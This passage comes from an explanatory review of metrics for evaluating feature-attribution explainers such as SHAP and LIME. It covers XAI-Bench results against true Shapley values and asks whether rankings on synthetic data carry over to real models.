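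The reversal is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one of these metrics alone. The low values of α are less conclusive, because the best explainer may differ from image to image. For x₁·x₂, the constant explanation (3, 2, 0) is exact at (2, 3, 1), and the constant explanation (1, 5, 0) is exact at (5, 1, 1). Infidelity correctly ranks a different one best at each point, but this change in ranking would lower α as if the metric were inconsistent.

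Of the three studies, only the decision-tree study tested infidelity, and its perfect explanation was of a type that infidelity cannot score fairly.

### Do rankings on synthetic functions carry over to real models?

In a footnote, Tomsett and colleagues report early experiments with very simple models for which they could construct true explanations. The results were of limited use because they did not indicate what happened with more complex models and data. The footnote gives no numbers.

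Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built XAI-Bench, which they describe in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared explainers on a neural network trained on artificial data with moderately correlated features, and on a decision tree trained on a simulated copy of a real data set about wine quality. They knew how the features were distributed, so they could calculate each model's true Shapley values. The table gives the correlation of each explainer's scores with those values (higher is better) and its infidelity.

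| Explainer | Shapley correlation, artificial data | Shapley correlation, simulated wine | Infidelity, artificial data | Infidelity, simulated wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | 0.036 | 0.212 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.050 | 0.234 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.053 | 0.234 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.019 | 0.234 |
| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
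| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.114 | 0.353 |

Infidelity and correlation with the true Shapley values disagree on the artificial data. L2X, which scores features by the information they carry about the output, ranks second on infidelity even though its scores have no correlation with the true Shapley values. The disagreement may be partly due to units, since infidelity treats scores as rates of change and Shapley values are not rates.

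The same four explainers lead the rankings by Shapley correlation, in the same order, on both data sets. On a simulated copy of forest-fire data, SHAP again had a higher correlation than LIME and MAPLE, although those two swapped places. The rankings by infidelity are not consistent, because MAPLE leads on the artificial data but ties with SHAP and LIME on the wine data, where the standard deviations, from 0.12 to 0.17, are too large to separate most of the explainers.

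The type of model and the correlation between features both affect such comparisons. Liu and colleagues also measured faithfulness, defined as the correlation between features' scores and the effects of removing them. By this measure, MAPLE did much worse on decision trees than on neural networks, and LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated. A ranking of explanation methods on a smooth model with independent features is therefore a poor guide to how they would rank on a decision tree with correlated features.

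There is also evidence that synthetic data can stand in for real data. To simulate the wine data, Liu and colleagues generated artificial features with the same correlations as the 11 real ones, then took the quality ratings from a nearest-neighbour model of the real wines. They trained three types of model on each dataset and explained them all on the same real wines. The explanations differed little between the two datasets. However, this does not show that the ranking of explainers is right for the real data, where nobody can calculate the true Shapley values. Carmichael and Scheirer found that SHAP came first on both synthetic formulas and models of real data, but their reference favoured SHAP in both settings, so this agreement does not confirm the ranking either.

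Metrics can also agree on real models. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 explainers on image classifiers with nine metrics. Their own method, which averages integrated gradients over baselines of random noise, came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. This agreement makes the result less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice of metric. But it can't replace a known true function, because the constant (3, 2, 0) also did well on every metric at the point where it happened to be right.

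*OpenXAI* (2022) uses synthetic data to provide true explanations and seven real data sets for realism. Liu and colleagues accept that there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real data, and advise analysts with a particular application to build a synthetic copy of their own data and test explainers on it.

The way the analyst builds a copy of the data limits which metrics can be computed on it. The quality ratings in the wine copy come from a nearest-neighbour model, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient cannot serve as the reference for cosine similarity or NMSE. To use the gradient as the reference, the analyst would have to generate the ratings from a smooth function fitted to the real data.
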